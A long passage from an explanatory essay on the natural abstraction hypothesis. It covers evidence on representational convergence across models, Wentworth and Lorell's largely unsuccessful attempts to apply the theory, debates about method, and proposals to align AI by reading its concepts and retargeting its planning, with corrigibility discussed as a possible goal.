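They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following Huh and colleagues' design. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose steadily with model size. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85, because that measure's chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs and hardly at all on width, so there was little to correct. Comparisons between video and language models gave the same pattern, although smaller video models showed little alignment however good the language model was.

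Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart those things are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and it is weaker than the Platonic version because two networks with the same overall geometry would also agree about neighbours. The language models they tested come from families first released in 2022 and 2023, so newer ones may behave differently.

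Agreement about neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. *Back Into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the overlap between text and image models falls substantially when the collection grows from about a thousand items to millions, and that the remaining agreement is coarse. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a beagle may be the other dogs. In a huge one, they are beagles in similar poses, which a text model can't identify from a caption like "a beagle in a park". This counts against the claim that models converge on one complete representation of reality. It is less of a problem for natural abstractions, which are supposed to leave out most detail, but the scores support only broad categories like "dog", not the finer distinctions that people also make.

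### Translation, shared features and brains

If two sets of representations have the same shape, it should be possible to match them without knowing which items correspond, just as you could line up two unlabelled maps of a country by the pattern of its towns. In 2025, a group at Cornell University used this approach to translate text embeddings between models, with a method called vec2vec. The translated embeddings had cosine similarities of roughly 0.75 to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. Even at 0.92, about 15 per cent of a vector's squared length is perpendicular to the correct one, and at 0.75 it is 44 per cent.

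Translation preserves the gist better than the detail. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that interacting agents need to resolve only the ambiguities that matter for their task. Vec2vec's success doesn't contradict the results of Gröger and colleagues, who compared models of text with models of images. It is also a less demanding test of convergence than theirs, because all the models learned from text.

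The evidence for shared features is strongest for simple ones. Humans, mice and many artificial networks have detectors for edges at particular angles, which are an efficient way to encode natural images. Huh and colleagues also cite "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. But researchers are more likely to notice features that match and make sense to them, so we can't tell from a list of matching features how much of a network it leaves out. Vision networks also contain neurons that respond to odd mixtures, such as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and these mixtures vary from model to model.

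Researchers can compare models with brains, which nobody trained. Under the Platonic hypothesis, scale and training push models towards an ideal representation that brains share. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that scale and training should therefore make models more like brains. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Very different vision models predict brain activity about equally well, which suggests that their common features matter more than their differences. However, better performance doesn't necessarily make a model more brain-like, and models rarely capture everything that different people's brains have in common.

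### One best representation or many

Bosch and colleagues argue that these similarities reflect shared constraints and do not show convergence on one best representation of reality. Biologists use the term "Umwelt" for the world as a particular animal perceives it and acts in it. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the color red. On their account, a system's representations depend on its senses, body, goals, resources and surroundings, and two systems have similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap. Today's vision models share many of these constraints with people. They learn from photographs that people took, often using categories that people named, and many of their designs borrow from human vision.

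Bosch and colleagues argue that if there were one best representation, the differences between systems should look like errors or noise. Instead, many of them are systematic and useful. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while humans have three. People who learn to read develop a brain region that responds to written words. People go mainly by shape, while standard image classifiers rely more on texture. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal, since animals can detect a solid obstacle by sight, touch or echolocation. But they expect such cases to reflect constraints that systems share, and they doubt that more data and a bigger brain would make a bee's representations human.

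The best reply is Wentworth's to Maxwell, that a mind's needs affect only which of the available concepts it uses. For example, people with ultraviolet cameras can learn about the same patterns that bees see. To refute this version of the hypothesis, a critic would need two capable systems that observe the same things for similar purposes but form slightly different concepts.

The texture-based classifiers come close to this. They learn from photographs that people also see, and their categories have the same names, but they draw the boundaries differently. A defender could answer that a child learns what an elephant is from moving animals seen at many distances, while the classifier gets only still pictures. Bosch and colleagues propose training models with more varied data, designs, goals and bodies to find out where the similarity stops. That would be a better test than adding more models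 of the kinds researchers have already compared.

### Choices of scale in physics

Another objection is that an observer's choices affect even thermodynamics, the source of the hypothesis's clearest example. Ludwig Boltzmann defined the entropy of a gas by counting the microscopic arrangements that fit its overall description. In classical physics, positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possibilities into small cells and count those, a procedure called coarse-graining. The laws that govern the molecules don't determine which cells to use, but without coarse-graining the entropy of an isolated gas never increases. If entropy depends on how an observer groups the arrangements, a different mind might group them differently and form different abstractions.

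The size of the cells doesn't matter much. If you measure each coordinate of position and momentum twice as finely, every overall state of a gas of N molecules contains 2⁶ᴺ times as many cells, so its entropy rises by 6N bits. Because the rise is the same for every state, the differences in entropy don't change, and these differences determine which way the gas will change.

Choosing which overall properties to track matters more, but the physics gives some guidance. Wentworth and Lorell note that chaos soon wipes out everything except the average energy, so a record of which molecules were moving left would quickly stop being useful. This answer works well for an isolated gas over long periods, but less well for systems that retain more of their details, because the details worth keeping then depend partly on how far ahead an observer wants to predict.

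A broader form of the objection is that physics uses different theories at different scales, and these do not always fit together smoothly. Ray optics treats light as straight lines and predicts infinite brightness where rays bunch together, as in the bright curve at the bottom of a cup. In fact, the light near the curve forms fine fringes, which ray optics cannot explain. A mind that interacted with the world mainly at the scale of those fringes might have concepts that are hard to express in terms of rays. Each scale could still have its own natural abstractions, but then only minds that dealt with the world at similar scales would be sure to share them.

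### Natural or merely convergent

The LessWrong post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) develops this more modest position. It suggests that learning systems may form similar abstractions when they have similar data and face similar pressures, without the world alone determining them. The post compares this to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes independently because both had to swim fast without wasting energy. That shape also depended on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, evolved a very different shape.

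Some of the pressures apply to every mind. Computation uses energy, so compressing information is useful. An apple has something like 10²⁵ microscopic degrees of freedom, but a mind that treats it as a single object can often use just a few numbers for its position and motion. According to the post, aliens would therefore probably share arithmetic and some notion of solid objects with us, but probably not "chair" or "promise" unless they studied Earth or learned from human data.

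Most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits this weaker hypothesis equally well. Cases where two systems disagree help distinguish the hypotheses. A standard image classifier labels ordinary photographs of apples correctly, but a change that people barely notice can make it label one a toaster with high confidence. Its concept of an apple therefore diverges from the human one outside ordinary images. The post describes classifiers that Fort and colleagues trained on several resolutions of each picture at once, requiring consistent answers. Changing these classifiers' answers took alterations that made sense to people, such as adding spikes to an elephant and colouring it green to turn it into a "dinosaur". So networks can learn something closer to the human concept from ordinary images, depending on their design.

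One commenter objected that the relevant pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal. If so, the two hypotheses make similar predictions about highly capable minds. The toaster example is evidence against this, at least for networks that already do well on ordinary images, because they did well without learning the human concept.

Another exchange was about whether concepts depend on how a mind measures similarity. Colours that are close in one coordinate system can be far apart in another, so different minds might group them differently. A defender replied that information theory avoids the problem, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible change of coordinates. For example, if points come from two overlapping sources and someone distorts the plot until no clusters are visible, you can still work out roughly which source each came from.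 This answers the objection about coordinates, but not the older one about how a mind divides its data into separate observations.

Robert Adragna has been working on how to test the hypothesis in language models as part of a fellowship with Dovetail. He asks whether results about the Platonic hypothesis count as evidence for natural abstractions, and whether any dataset can represent the world without bias. Both questions are still open. He has also raised a problem for any such test. A collection of dogs has the natural latent "dog", but each smaller group, such as the grey dogs with three legs, may have one too, and twenty dogs can form more than a million groups. Unless the theory predicts which of these latents a model will learn, researchers could count almost any feature they found as a success.

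An informal experiment described on LessWrong suggests that the need to compress may help determine whether learning systems form the same concepts. A network that could memorise its training text reached 97 per cent accuracy on it but learned nothing that transferred to other text. A network of the same design, trained on a collection too large to memorise, reached only about 43 per cent accuracy but could sort passages from unfamiliar novels into coherent groups. If this result holds up, two networks of the same design can form very different concepts depending on how much they have to compress their training text.

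### Concepts inherited from people

Language models are a poor test of the hypothesis because people wrote their training data. A model trained to predict human writing benefits from learning the concept "chair", whether or not chairs are a natural category. Photographs have a similar problem because people choose what to photograph and how to frame it. When a vision model and a language model form the same concept, this may be because the concept is natural or because both learned it from people.

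Colour shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Huh and colleagues found that models learn roughly the same arrangement of colours from images as from text, and that this arrangement resembles human colour perception. But ordinary cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, and people with the same kind of eyes wrote the text. The agreement could therefore come from human vision as easily as from the properties of light.

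Scientific data offer a cleaner test because human language has much less influence on them, although people still choose which molecules and galaxies to study. Models of molecules represent small molecules in highly similar ways, whether they use chemical formulas written as text, diagrams of bonds or the positions of atoms in space. Models that predict the forces between atoms also become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Universe*, by Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, proposes a similar test with astronomical data, in which researchers can compare what models learn with physical quantities that astronomers already use to describe galaxies.

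These tests are more convincing for physical concepts than for social ones. A model can learn about molecules from measurements, but nearly everything it learns about promises or consent comes from people who already have those concepts. A concept copied from people may still be useful for alignment while the model continues to learn from human data. However, developers are using more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The model should keep a concept through that change in training if the structure of the world favours it, but might lose one it only copied from people.

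## Attempts to find natural abstractions in real systems

Researchers who compare networks mostly use general measures of similarity that are not based on the theory of natural abstractions. Wentworth wanted a tool based on the theory to list the natural abstractions in any system, such as a simulated gas or a trained network. He could then check whether different networks had learned these abstractions and whether people use them too. He developed the early theorems largely to make such a tool fast enough to run. Since 2021, he and a few others have tried to apply the theory to a handful of systems, with little success.

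### Early simulations and a network that draws digits

The first attempt, "Computing Natural Abstractions: Linear Approximation", appeared on LessWrong nine days after Wentworth announced the project in April 2021. A linear approximation treats every effect as proportional to its cause, which makes long-range influences much easier to calculate. According to *Natural Abstractions*, this approach did not work.

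The line of billiard balls shows one way a linear approximation can fail. Small errors there can grow a billionfold in nine collisions. Because a direction can't change by more than a full turn, this sensitivity destroys the information about the first angle, while the total energy survives. But the same sensitivity makes the first angle look like the most important thing to know about the system in a linear approximation, and the total energy look unimportant by comparison.

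In 2022, Wentworth and another researcher, Jeffery Andrade, both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of square cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules are completely known, and people who watch the game soon notice recurring objects. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. A good method should find gliders without anyone specifying them in advance. At the end of the year, Wentworth said that the attempts had basically not worked, and he had not written them up.

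The Game of Life differs from a gas in ways that may matter. The number of live cells isn't conserved, and a glider lasts only until it hits something. The rules also erase information even without noise, since a grid with one live cell and a grid with none look the same a step later. One of Wentworth's readers expected simulated worlds without conservation laws to need different abstractions from ours. Wentworth guessed that locality (things directly affecting only their neighbours) matters most, and that other local universes would have many of the same abstractions. Since the game is local, the failure there is mild evidence against his guess, unless the algorithm was at fault.

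He had more success that summer with a small network that generates images like those in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He looked for information that survives over a distance, which is how the Telephone Theorem characterizes abstractions. In a picture of a 7, for example, the top and bottom of the long stroke share its slant and thickness, but a ragged edge at one point is little help in predicting the edge elsewhere. Wentworth reported at the time that the experiment worked quite well, but later explained that his standard had been low, because he was content to move anything in the picture in any natural way.

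### The image editor

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had worked out natural latents, which allow for approximation, and thought this removed the main theoretical obstacle. They then turned to the theory-practice gap, the work needed to turn a correct theorem into a tool that works on a real system. They planned to build a product, learn from its users how well the theory worked, and keep improving both.

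Wentworth and Lorell chose to build an image editor that would let people edit natural latents found inside a standard image generator. Such a generator turns a list of internal numbers into a picture, but changing one of those numbers may alter several things at once. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. Other people had already built similar editors, so this one had to produce noticeably more natural edits to count as evidence for the theory.

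They tried to cross the gap as fast as possible by always choosing the easiest and crudest option. They thought this would probably fail but expected to learn from the failure. After three or four months, the editor did not work very well, and they had learned almost nothing useful. They now call the project a pretty major mistake. Wentworth estimates that it went about as well as the experiment with digits, though they were aiming much higher this time.

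The failure taught them little because the editor relied on shortcuts, which left them unable to tell several explanations apart. Suppose an edit that should move a head also blurs the wall behind it. A shortcut in the calculation may have produced a variable that wasn't a natural latent. If it was one, the network may not store heads separately from walls, or natural latents may not match the concepts that people use. The last two explanations would count against different parts of the hypothesis, while a bad shortcut would count against neither. Testing each step on pictures with known answers would have been slower, but they could then have traced a failure to a particular step.

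### Fluids and a second image project

Later in 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. A fluid simulator typically divides space into cells and tracks the average flow in each. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation increases about sixteenfold. Engineers therefore use coarse cells and add formulas for the combined effect of eddies too small for the cells to capture. Ideally, the theory of natural latents would provide the right summaries at every scale, so that nobody had to devise them. Wentworth thought that a simulator built this way would make today's simulators obsolete.

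A fluid simulator could be a better test than the image editor. Fluids, like gases, can be chaotic, and anyone can compare two simulators by their accuracy for a given amount of computing time, without judging whether an edit looks natural. But a successful simulator would show little about human concepts. By the end of 2024, the project had produced nothing notable, and Wentworth expected it to have its own difficult gap between theory and practice.

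By then, he and Lorell had begun another project with an image generator. They announced no result from it in the 2025 update of *The Plan*. They described natural latents as a first foothold on the problem and said they were mainly looking for the next one, but didn't yet know what it would look like.

### Pictures or text

Most researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, work on language models. Wentworth considers this a mistake because he wants to know which patterns in the physical world a network has learned, and text consists of symbols people have already chosen to describe that world.

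Patterns among words may not match patterns among the things they name. For example, people write about black sheep more often than the animals' colouring would suggest, partly because the phrase has another meaning and partly because few people mention that a sheep is white. A researcher who finds this association in a language model still has to work out how it relates to real sheep. Photographers also choose their subjects, but a photograph shows the animal more directly than text does.

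Wentworth's views drew several replies at the end of 2024. One was that images are far messier than text. The coloured dots that make up a photograph of a chair change with every shift of light or angle, while the word "chair" maps neatly onto a concept people use. Wentworth answered that the step from dots to chairs is one of the main things he wants to understand, because it connects what is inside a network to what is outside it. Another participant added that the simplest concepts are mostly nouns, which text supplies ready-made, so there is little to discover about how a language model picks them out.

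Another reply was that the choice between images and text hardly matters yet. Interpretability researchers are still asking basic questions, such as why networks divide into modules and how they correct their own errors, and the answers are probably much the same for both. Wentworth saw this focus as the problem, because these questions are about a network's internals, while safety depends on what those internals represent in the world. He expects that connecting the internals to what they represent will be easier with images.

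The reply is a good one if the goal is to find general laws of learning, since such laws should hold for both kinds of network. It is a weaker defence of using language models to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a language model can copy its concepts from the people who wrote its training data.

There is also a practical argument for language models. One participant said interpretability researchers often find that more of their methods work on larger, more capable models, perhaps because those models have better-organised representations. Another thought, without much confidence, that larger models would be harder to interpret. A third suggested trying Wentworth's ideas on image models far bigger than their task requires, which might get the benefits of size without switching to text. A network with spare capacity may be less likely to store several features in the same units,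 but training one could cost more than two independent researchers can afford.

Wentworth also worries that discoveries about today's networks won't be relevant to later ones. If a future system works like a society of simulated speakers, a researcher who understands how one speaker chooses words may still not understand what the system does. This worry is a good reason to study patterns in the world, which stay the same whatever networks people build. It is not a reason to choose image networks over language models, because either kind could become outdated.

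### Starting from physical systems

In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell describe two research directions. In the territory-first direction, researchers look for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries uniquely suitable, as chaos makes energy a uniquely suitable summary of a gas. Nearly all of Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents belongs here. That work can already help divide a summary into parts. In an electronic circuit, they look for components of the summary that are natural latents over particular pieces of hardware. The voltage of a wire is plausibly one, because you can measure it anywhere along the wire.

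But the theory still leaves mostly open how to represent a summary, a gap that Chan, Lang and Jenner had pointed out in the earlier theorems. For example, a ship's grid coordinates contain the same information as its distance and direction from port, but coordinates make it easier to add up the legs of a voyage, while distance and direction make it easier to steer home. Wentworth and Lorell would like to know which representations are natural, as well as which information is.

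Researchers also need an account of the laws that connect high-level variables. Natural latents might identify voltage and current as variables to track without showing that V = IR. For a gas, they might identify temperature and volume without showing that halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure. This is a big omission because people use abstractions largely to make predictions.

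Another puzzle is why people so often describe systems with diagrams of parts and connections, such as circuit diagrams and charts of which tasks depend on which. Mathematicians call these string diagrams. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether every natural high-level description can take this form and, if so, whether anyone can prove it.

One commenter attributed the diagrams to the limits of the human mind. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows for anyone to follow. A computer can get the answer by simulating the molecules, and people then draw diagrams of the program instead. Another commenter thought a coarser question, such as why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −108°C, might have a readable explanation. A third traced the diagrams to physics. On this view, the lines show influence travelling through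 time, and the gaps between them show which things don't affect each other.

If diagrams of this kind reflect how causes work, an AI should find them useful too. If people use them only because they can't keep track of many interactions at once, an AI with a larger working memory might have accurate summaries that nobody could draw. The methanol example suggests that which explanation is right may depend on the precision required.

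Finally, Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to generate realistic detail from a summary. In a picture of a lawn, the type of grass and the direction of the light may capture everything you can learn about one corner from the opposite corner. But to draw a small square in the middle, you also need to know what crosses its edges. Those edges have to look like real grass too, so drawing them poses the same problem. If every pixel is black or white, the 44 pixels surrounding a 10-by-10 square have 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, possible patterns, and nearly all of them look nothing like a lawn. Image generators have learned to produce realistic detail, but nobody can yet derive a method for doing so from the theory.

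### Starting from trained networks

The mind-first direction is to train several kinds of network on images or video, study how each represents the physical systems in its data, and look for what the representations have in common. Most interpretability research doesn't do this. Wentworth and Lorell hope to find general laws for how networks come to store patterns from their data, without first knowing what those patterns are. They could then examine a trained network to identify the natural abstractions in its environment. They say they understand this direction less well than the other.

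One difficulty is that a network may not store a pattern if its task doesn't require it. A network that counts the coins in a photograph, for example, doesn't need the dates on them. A commenter who raised this problem was more hopeful about networks trained to reconstruct their data or to predict what comes next, which can ignore less of the data.

Wentworth and Lorell think that the mind-first direction will probably need singular learning theory or something like it. The theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour. Think of each setting as a point in a landscape whose height is the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Around a solution, let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

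V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The number λ is called the learning coefficient. The smaller it is, the larger the region of low loss around the solution. Suppose a network has a single parameter w. If the loss is w², λ is 1/2, and the settings with a loss below one in a hundred million cover a width of 0.0002. If the loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4, and they cover a width of 0.02, a hundred times as much.

An ideal Bayesian learner considers every setting and weighs each by how well it explains the data, so a solution gains weight from the room around it as well as from its accuracy. After n examples, the learner favours whichever solution has the lowest value of

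nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a crude one, but a learning coefficient 10 higher. After 1,000 examples, its accuracy saves it 10 points and its complexity costs it 69, so the crude solution wins. After 10,000 examples, it saves 100 points at a cost of 92 and wins instead. The theory therefore explains how a Bayesian learner can switch to a more complex solution once it has enough data. Wentworth and Lorell say this is the right way to picture learning, but that it doesn't directly explain how the structure of the environment ends up inside the network.

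A commenter on the 2025 update objected that real networks don't learn like Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner compares every point in the landscape, but the usual training methods adjust the parameters step by step, using information from nearby points. Evolution also searches locally. A solution can therefore occupy a large region of the landscape and still be practically impossible to reach.

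The commenter roughly estimated that the number of steps needed to find a solution grows exponentially with the largest piece the network has to learn at once. If each additional part doubles the search, a solution with 120 parts that are useless until all of them are in place would take about 10³⁶ steps. It would take only about 2 × 10¹⁵ if the network could first learn two useful pieces of 50 parts each, and then a piece of 30 that connects them. (The pieces add up to more than 120 because the connection can make some parts redundant.) The commenter had not worked this out in detail or tested it, but some problems behave like the first case. For example, a network might have to say whether an odd number of ten particular switches are on in a long row set at random, without being told which ten matter. A network that has identified nine of the ten still does no better than guessing, so it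 has no partial success to build on.

If the commenter is right, a network's concepts depend partly on which ones it can reach by small improvements. Two networks might then learn different concepts from the same data because they took different routes, which would be evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. But learning by small improvements could also make networks more alike, by limiting them all to concepts they can build up in stages. A later reviewer of *Natural Abstractions* similarly argued that the research needs more contact with learning theory. Any claim about what all minds learn depends on how much data and computation each concept takes to learn.

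Wentworth and Lorell suggest other approaches, including commutative diagrams, in which two routes from the same starting point give the same result. For example, you could simulate every molecule of a gas for a minute and then calculate the energy, or calculate the energy now and forecast it a minute ahead. If energy is a good summary, the answers agree. When researchers apply such diagrams to neural networks, the approximate solutions include sparse activations, where only a few units are active at once. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest treating the network itself as a physical system and looking for natural latents among its parts. They don't claim that either idea explains how the network stores information about its environment.

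### Disputes about method

In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in *Natural Abstractions* that nobody had run a major experiment on the hypothesis, almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it. On three occasions in 2021, Wentworth had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought ordinary interpretability research was already providing more evidence on whether different networks learn the same things. In one study they cite, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations, and learned them in different orders, even when they had the same design and were trained on the data in the same sequence.

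The reviewers also wanted Wentworth to engage more with existing research. Information bottleneck methods, for example, already look for a short summary of one variable that preserves information about another. The reviewers accepted that some people could develop ideas while others tested and formalized them, but nobody had volunteered to do the testing and formalizing. The Telephone Theorem had been public for about a year and a half before the reviewers wrote the first full formal proof.

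Wentworth thinks current interpretability research often translates a network into readable pseudocode without establishing what the pseudocode refers to in the world. The reviewers, Chan, Lang and Jenner, replied that these tasks go together. If a unit seems to detect cars, researchers can check whether its inputs come from units that detect wheels and windows, to help confirm what it represents. Wentworth answered that this works for small, simple circuits such as edge detectors, but soon fails in the later layers of a network. One of the reviewers agreed that the method had so far relied on simple cases, though the two of them might still disagree about how to extend it.

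Wentworth defended the lack of experiments mainly by arguing that researchers often fail to measure what they think they are measuring. For example, two networks that respond to the same photographs of trees may both be responding only to green textures. He said he had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but it was hardest to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing for the details he was still working out. He ran experiments when he expected them to help him reach the right answer quickly, not to convince critics.

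The image editor supports this defence, since he and Lorell learned very little from months of practical work on it. But the defence can't excuse a lack of tests indefinitely, and some experiments are informative without a finished theory. The networks that learned different representations of groups are evidence about convergence, whatever the right definition of an abstraction turns out to be. A defender could reasonably reply that an algebra exercise is a poor stand-in for the physical world. That is a reason to run similar experiments on physical data, which is close to what the mind-first direction proposes.

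Wentworth pointed out in 2022 that when theory advances faster than expected and practice more slowly, the theory may be losing touch with reality, though he wasn't yet very worried. When a reader reminded him of this two years later, he said that crossing the gap between theory and practice had since been about as hard as he expected. He and Lorell also defend doing theory first in *The Plan*, arguing that trial and error tends to succeed in engineering only where good theory has already narrowed the options.

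Some readers of the 2025 update thought the theory had come too early. One said Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, an error Francis Bacon criticised in followers of Aristotle. This reader thought natural latents lump together particular objects, such as one rigid body, and categories, such as "tree", although the study of meaning in language begins by distinguishing them. The reader recommended studying individual words in detail and generalising slowly. An earlier commenter on Wentworth and Lorell similarly noted that thermodynamics began with the observation that heat can move things and arrived at entropy much later. The commenter argued that a theory that begins with "dogs are things" and works backwards has assumed the concept it should explain.

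Another reader doubted that there is a general theory of good concepts, and compared looking for one to looking for the formula for a strong economy, since both depend on many separate ideas. This reader guessed that thousands of people have contributed as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. The reader who had cited Bacon thought this undervalued Wentworth as a philosopher of alignment, but still wasn't sure that his mathematics was useful.

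The comparison with an economy goes too far, because a theory can be useful without explaining every case. The theorem that a mediator determines anything redundant is true whether the latent describes a single rock or all trees. The complaint about examples is harder to answer. Wentworth and Lorell say they get feedback by checking their mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, but their clearest successes are cases like the gas, where physicists already knew the right summary. Finding a new and useful summary of a fluid, for instance, would be much stronger evidence that the theory applies beyond the examples that inspired it.

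## How a theory of abstraction would help align an AI

A theory of abstraction that worked on fluids as well as gases would not align an AI by itself. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth proposes that researchers would use the theory to read an AI's concepts reliably, look through those concepts for something worth aiming at, and then point the AI's planning at it.

Wentworth calls this a typical path among many that might work. He looks for problems that block many paths at once, rather than trying to make this particular one happen. Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, for example, would have needed quick prototypes and ways to see electric fields, whichever design turned out to work. Wentworth thinks alignment researchers similarly need to understand abstraction, whichever path turns out to work.

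### Choosing the wrong units

A researcher who wants to find the concept "car" inside a network has to decide where to look. The concept might correspond to a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a layer outputs), or a simple component of a weight matrix. Researchers usually pick a kind of structure that is easy to measure and hope that each one represents a single concept. Many turn out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that the researchers have chosen the wrong units.

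He compares the mistake to a company that splits a big job between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets. The managers decide the teams need to consult each other only about office space. The widget testers then plan to install a machine that shakes the whole building and to pay someone to remove all the company's rocks. Neither plan affects office space, so nobody checks with the rock team. There may be a good way to divide the job, but someone has to study the job to find it.

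Describing a simple system in the wrong terms can make it look very complicated. Suppose a network outputs yes whenever x is greater than y, where both are numbers between 0 and 1, and a researcher tries to describe it using only questions about one number at a time. They can divide the range of x into strips and use a single cut-off for y in each. With 25 strips, the description is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and reducing that to 0.01 per cent takes 2,500 strips. A researcher who uses x − y needs to ask only whether it is greater than 0.

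Attempts to edit what language models know suggest that researchers don't yet have the right units for that knowledge. ROME, a method from 2022, changes a fact by slightly adjusting a model's weights. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes using it to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The edited model talks about the tower as though it stood in Rome, but doesn't mention the tower when the subject is Rome. Similarly, editing a fact about cheese doesn't change what the model says about particular cheeses. The essay suggests that the model may have a unified picture of the world that researchers haven't found, or that only more capable systems develop one. The models in these experiments are several years old, so the results are weak evidence about which explanation fits current systems.

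Polysemantic units might also be unavoidable if the world has important detail at every scale. Wentworth held a similar view of biology as a student, when he told a professor that evolved organisms had no reason to be understandable. A textbook by the biologist Uri Alon changed his mind by showing that the networks in real cells are full of patterns people can interpret, even though mutations can easily connect almost any of a cell's gene regulators to any other. He recalls that most people also expected neural networks to be inscrutable, until the interpretability researcher Chris Olah produced pictures of what individual neurons detect. These cases show that evolution and training can produce readable structure, but not that all the important structure is readable.

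### The hoped-for theorem and instrument

Wentworth hopes that research on physical systems and research on trained networks will together produce what he calls a grand theorem. It would state that when evolution or training shapes a system, certain structures inside the system come to match natural abstractions in its environment. A researcher could then find the structures that track the same cars in a human brain and in a network, and translate between them. The theory behind the theorem should also explain why these structures are the right units, so that researchers don't have to guess which ones to use.

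The human side of the translation also needs work. Researchers often label a structure they find with a phrase such as "people in danger", but someone then has to check that the structure matches what readers understand by the phrase, even in unusual cases. Wentworth would prefer a mathematical description, because a good definition keeps working when someone tries hard to get around it.

Wentworth's example is a secure device that might leak information by radio. Engineers can't guarantee its security by ensuring that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak reveals only whether it is zero. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper learns 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits. If the engineers require zero mutual information instead, no eavesdropper can learn anything from the leak. Wentworth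 wants equally robust definitions for the concepts inside an AI.

The theorem would also let researchers build what Wentworth calls a pragmascope, an instrument for measuring which structures in an environment are natural abstractions. Its user would train a network on the environment, find the internal structures described in the theorem, and translate them into a readable form. In a simulation of bacteria, for example, it should identify each bacterium as a thing and its offspring as copies, although no two match atom for atom. Wentworth thinks the instrument would transform philosophy, because he estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of philosophy is working out precisely what people mean by intuitive concepts. However, if the theorem were wrong, the instrument might still produce a tidy list of things, and its users would need another way to notice the mistake.

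An earlier experiment shows why Wentworth wants the theorem before he looks for minds inside physical systems. He took equations that biologists had fitted to the way *E. coli* swims towards food and searched them for a simple probabilistic model of the world. The calculation was easy, but the answer was extremely unstable because the problem had too few constraints to single out one model. Wentworth suspects that one missing constraint is that the variables in a creature's model should correspond to things around it. The theorem is supposed to specify that correspondence.

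Nobody has proved such a theorem or stated it precisely. Natural latents are a start on the physical side. On the network side, the 2025 update of *The Plan* refers readers to an unfinished earlier piece for a rough sense of what Wentworth and Lorell are looking for, though they say it is probably not the right approach.

### Retargeting the search

Once researchers can read an AI's concepts, Wentworth would use them to change what the AI plans for. The proposal, retargeting the search, assumes that a capable AI contains a general planning process that accepts many different goals. In a simple version, the AI chooses

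best plan = the p that maximises G(M(p))

where M(p) is the outcome that the AI's model of the world predicts for plan p, and G scores outcomes. Researchers would replace G and leave everything else alone, much as a driver enters a new address in a satnav without changing its maps or its method of finding routes. But the address has to be in a form that the satnav accepts. M describes outcomes in the AI's own concepts, so researchers have to write the new G in those concepts too.

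*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that researchers could manage without understanding an AI's planning process if they could read and edit its model of the world. They could use the model's concepts to define a goal and train the AI more precisely towards it. They could also keep the model, discard the rest of the AI, and train a new decision-maker or write a search procedure by hand. According to the essay, a world model should be easier to read than an AI's goals or habits because many parts of the AI have to look things up in it. The model should therefore store its concepts in a consistent format, and someone who worked out that format could decode them all at once.

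The researchers would still have to choose a goal for the AI. Wentworth originally aimed at human values in full, but by the end of 2022 he had decided that the choice should depend on which goals are easy to express in an AI's concepts. Researchers would have to examine those concepts to find out. One possibility is corrigibility, which means accepting correction from the people in charge, including being changed or switched off. An AI with this goal could be useful before anyone worked out exactly what people value.

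Wentworth had doubted that corrigibility was a single concept. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described it with a list of desirable behaviours, and their attempts to formalise it clashed with the standard picture of an agent that maximises expected utility. He reconsidered after Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, argued that an AI that builds another AI, and knows it may be making mistakes, has reason to want the new one to accept correction. If any builder would want this, corrigibility may have a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. One reader thought the argument circular, since an AI without the concept might give its successor the right goals instead. Wentworth concluded only that corrigibility might be a real concept, and in 2023 he listed it among the problems to tackle after the theorem.

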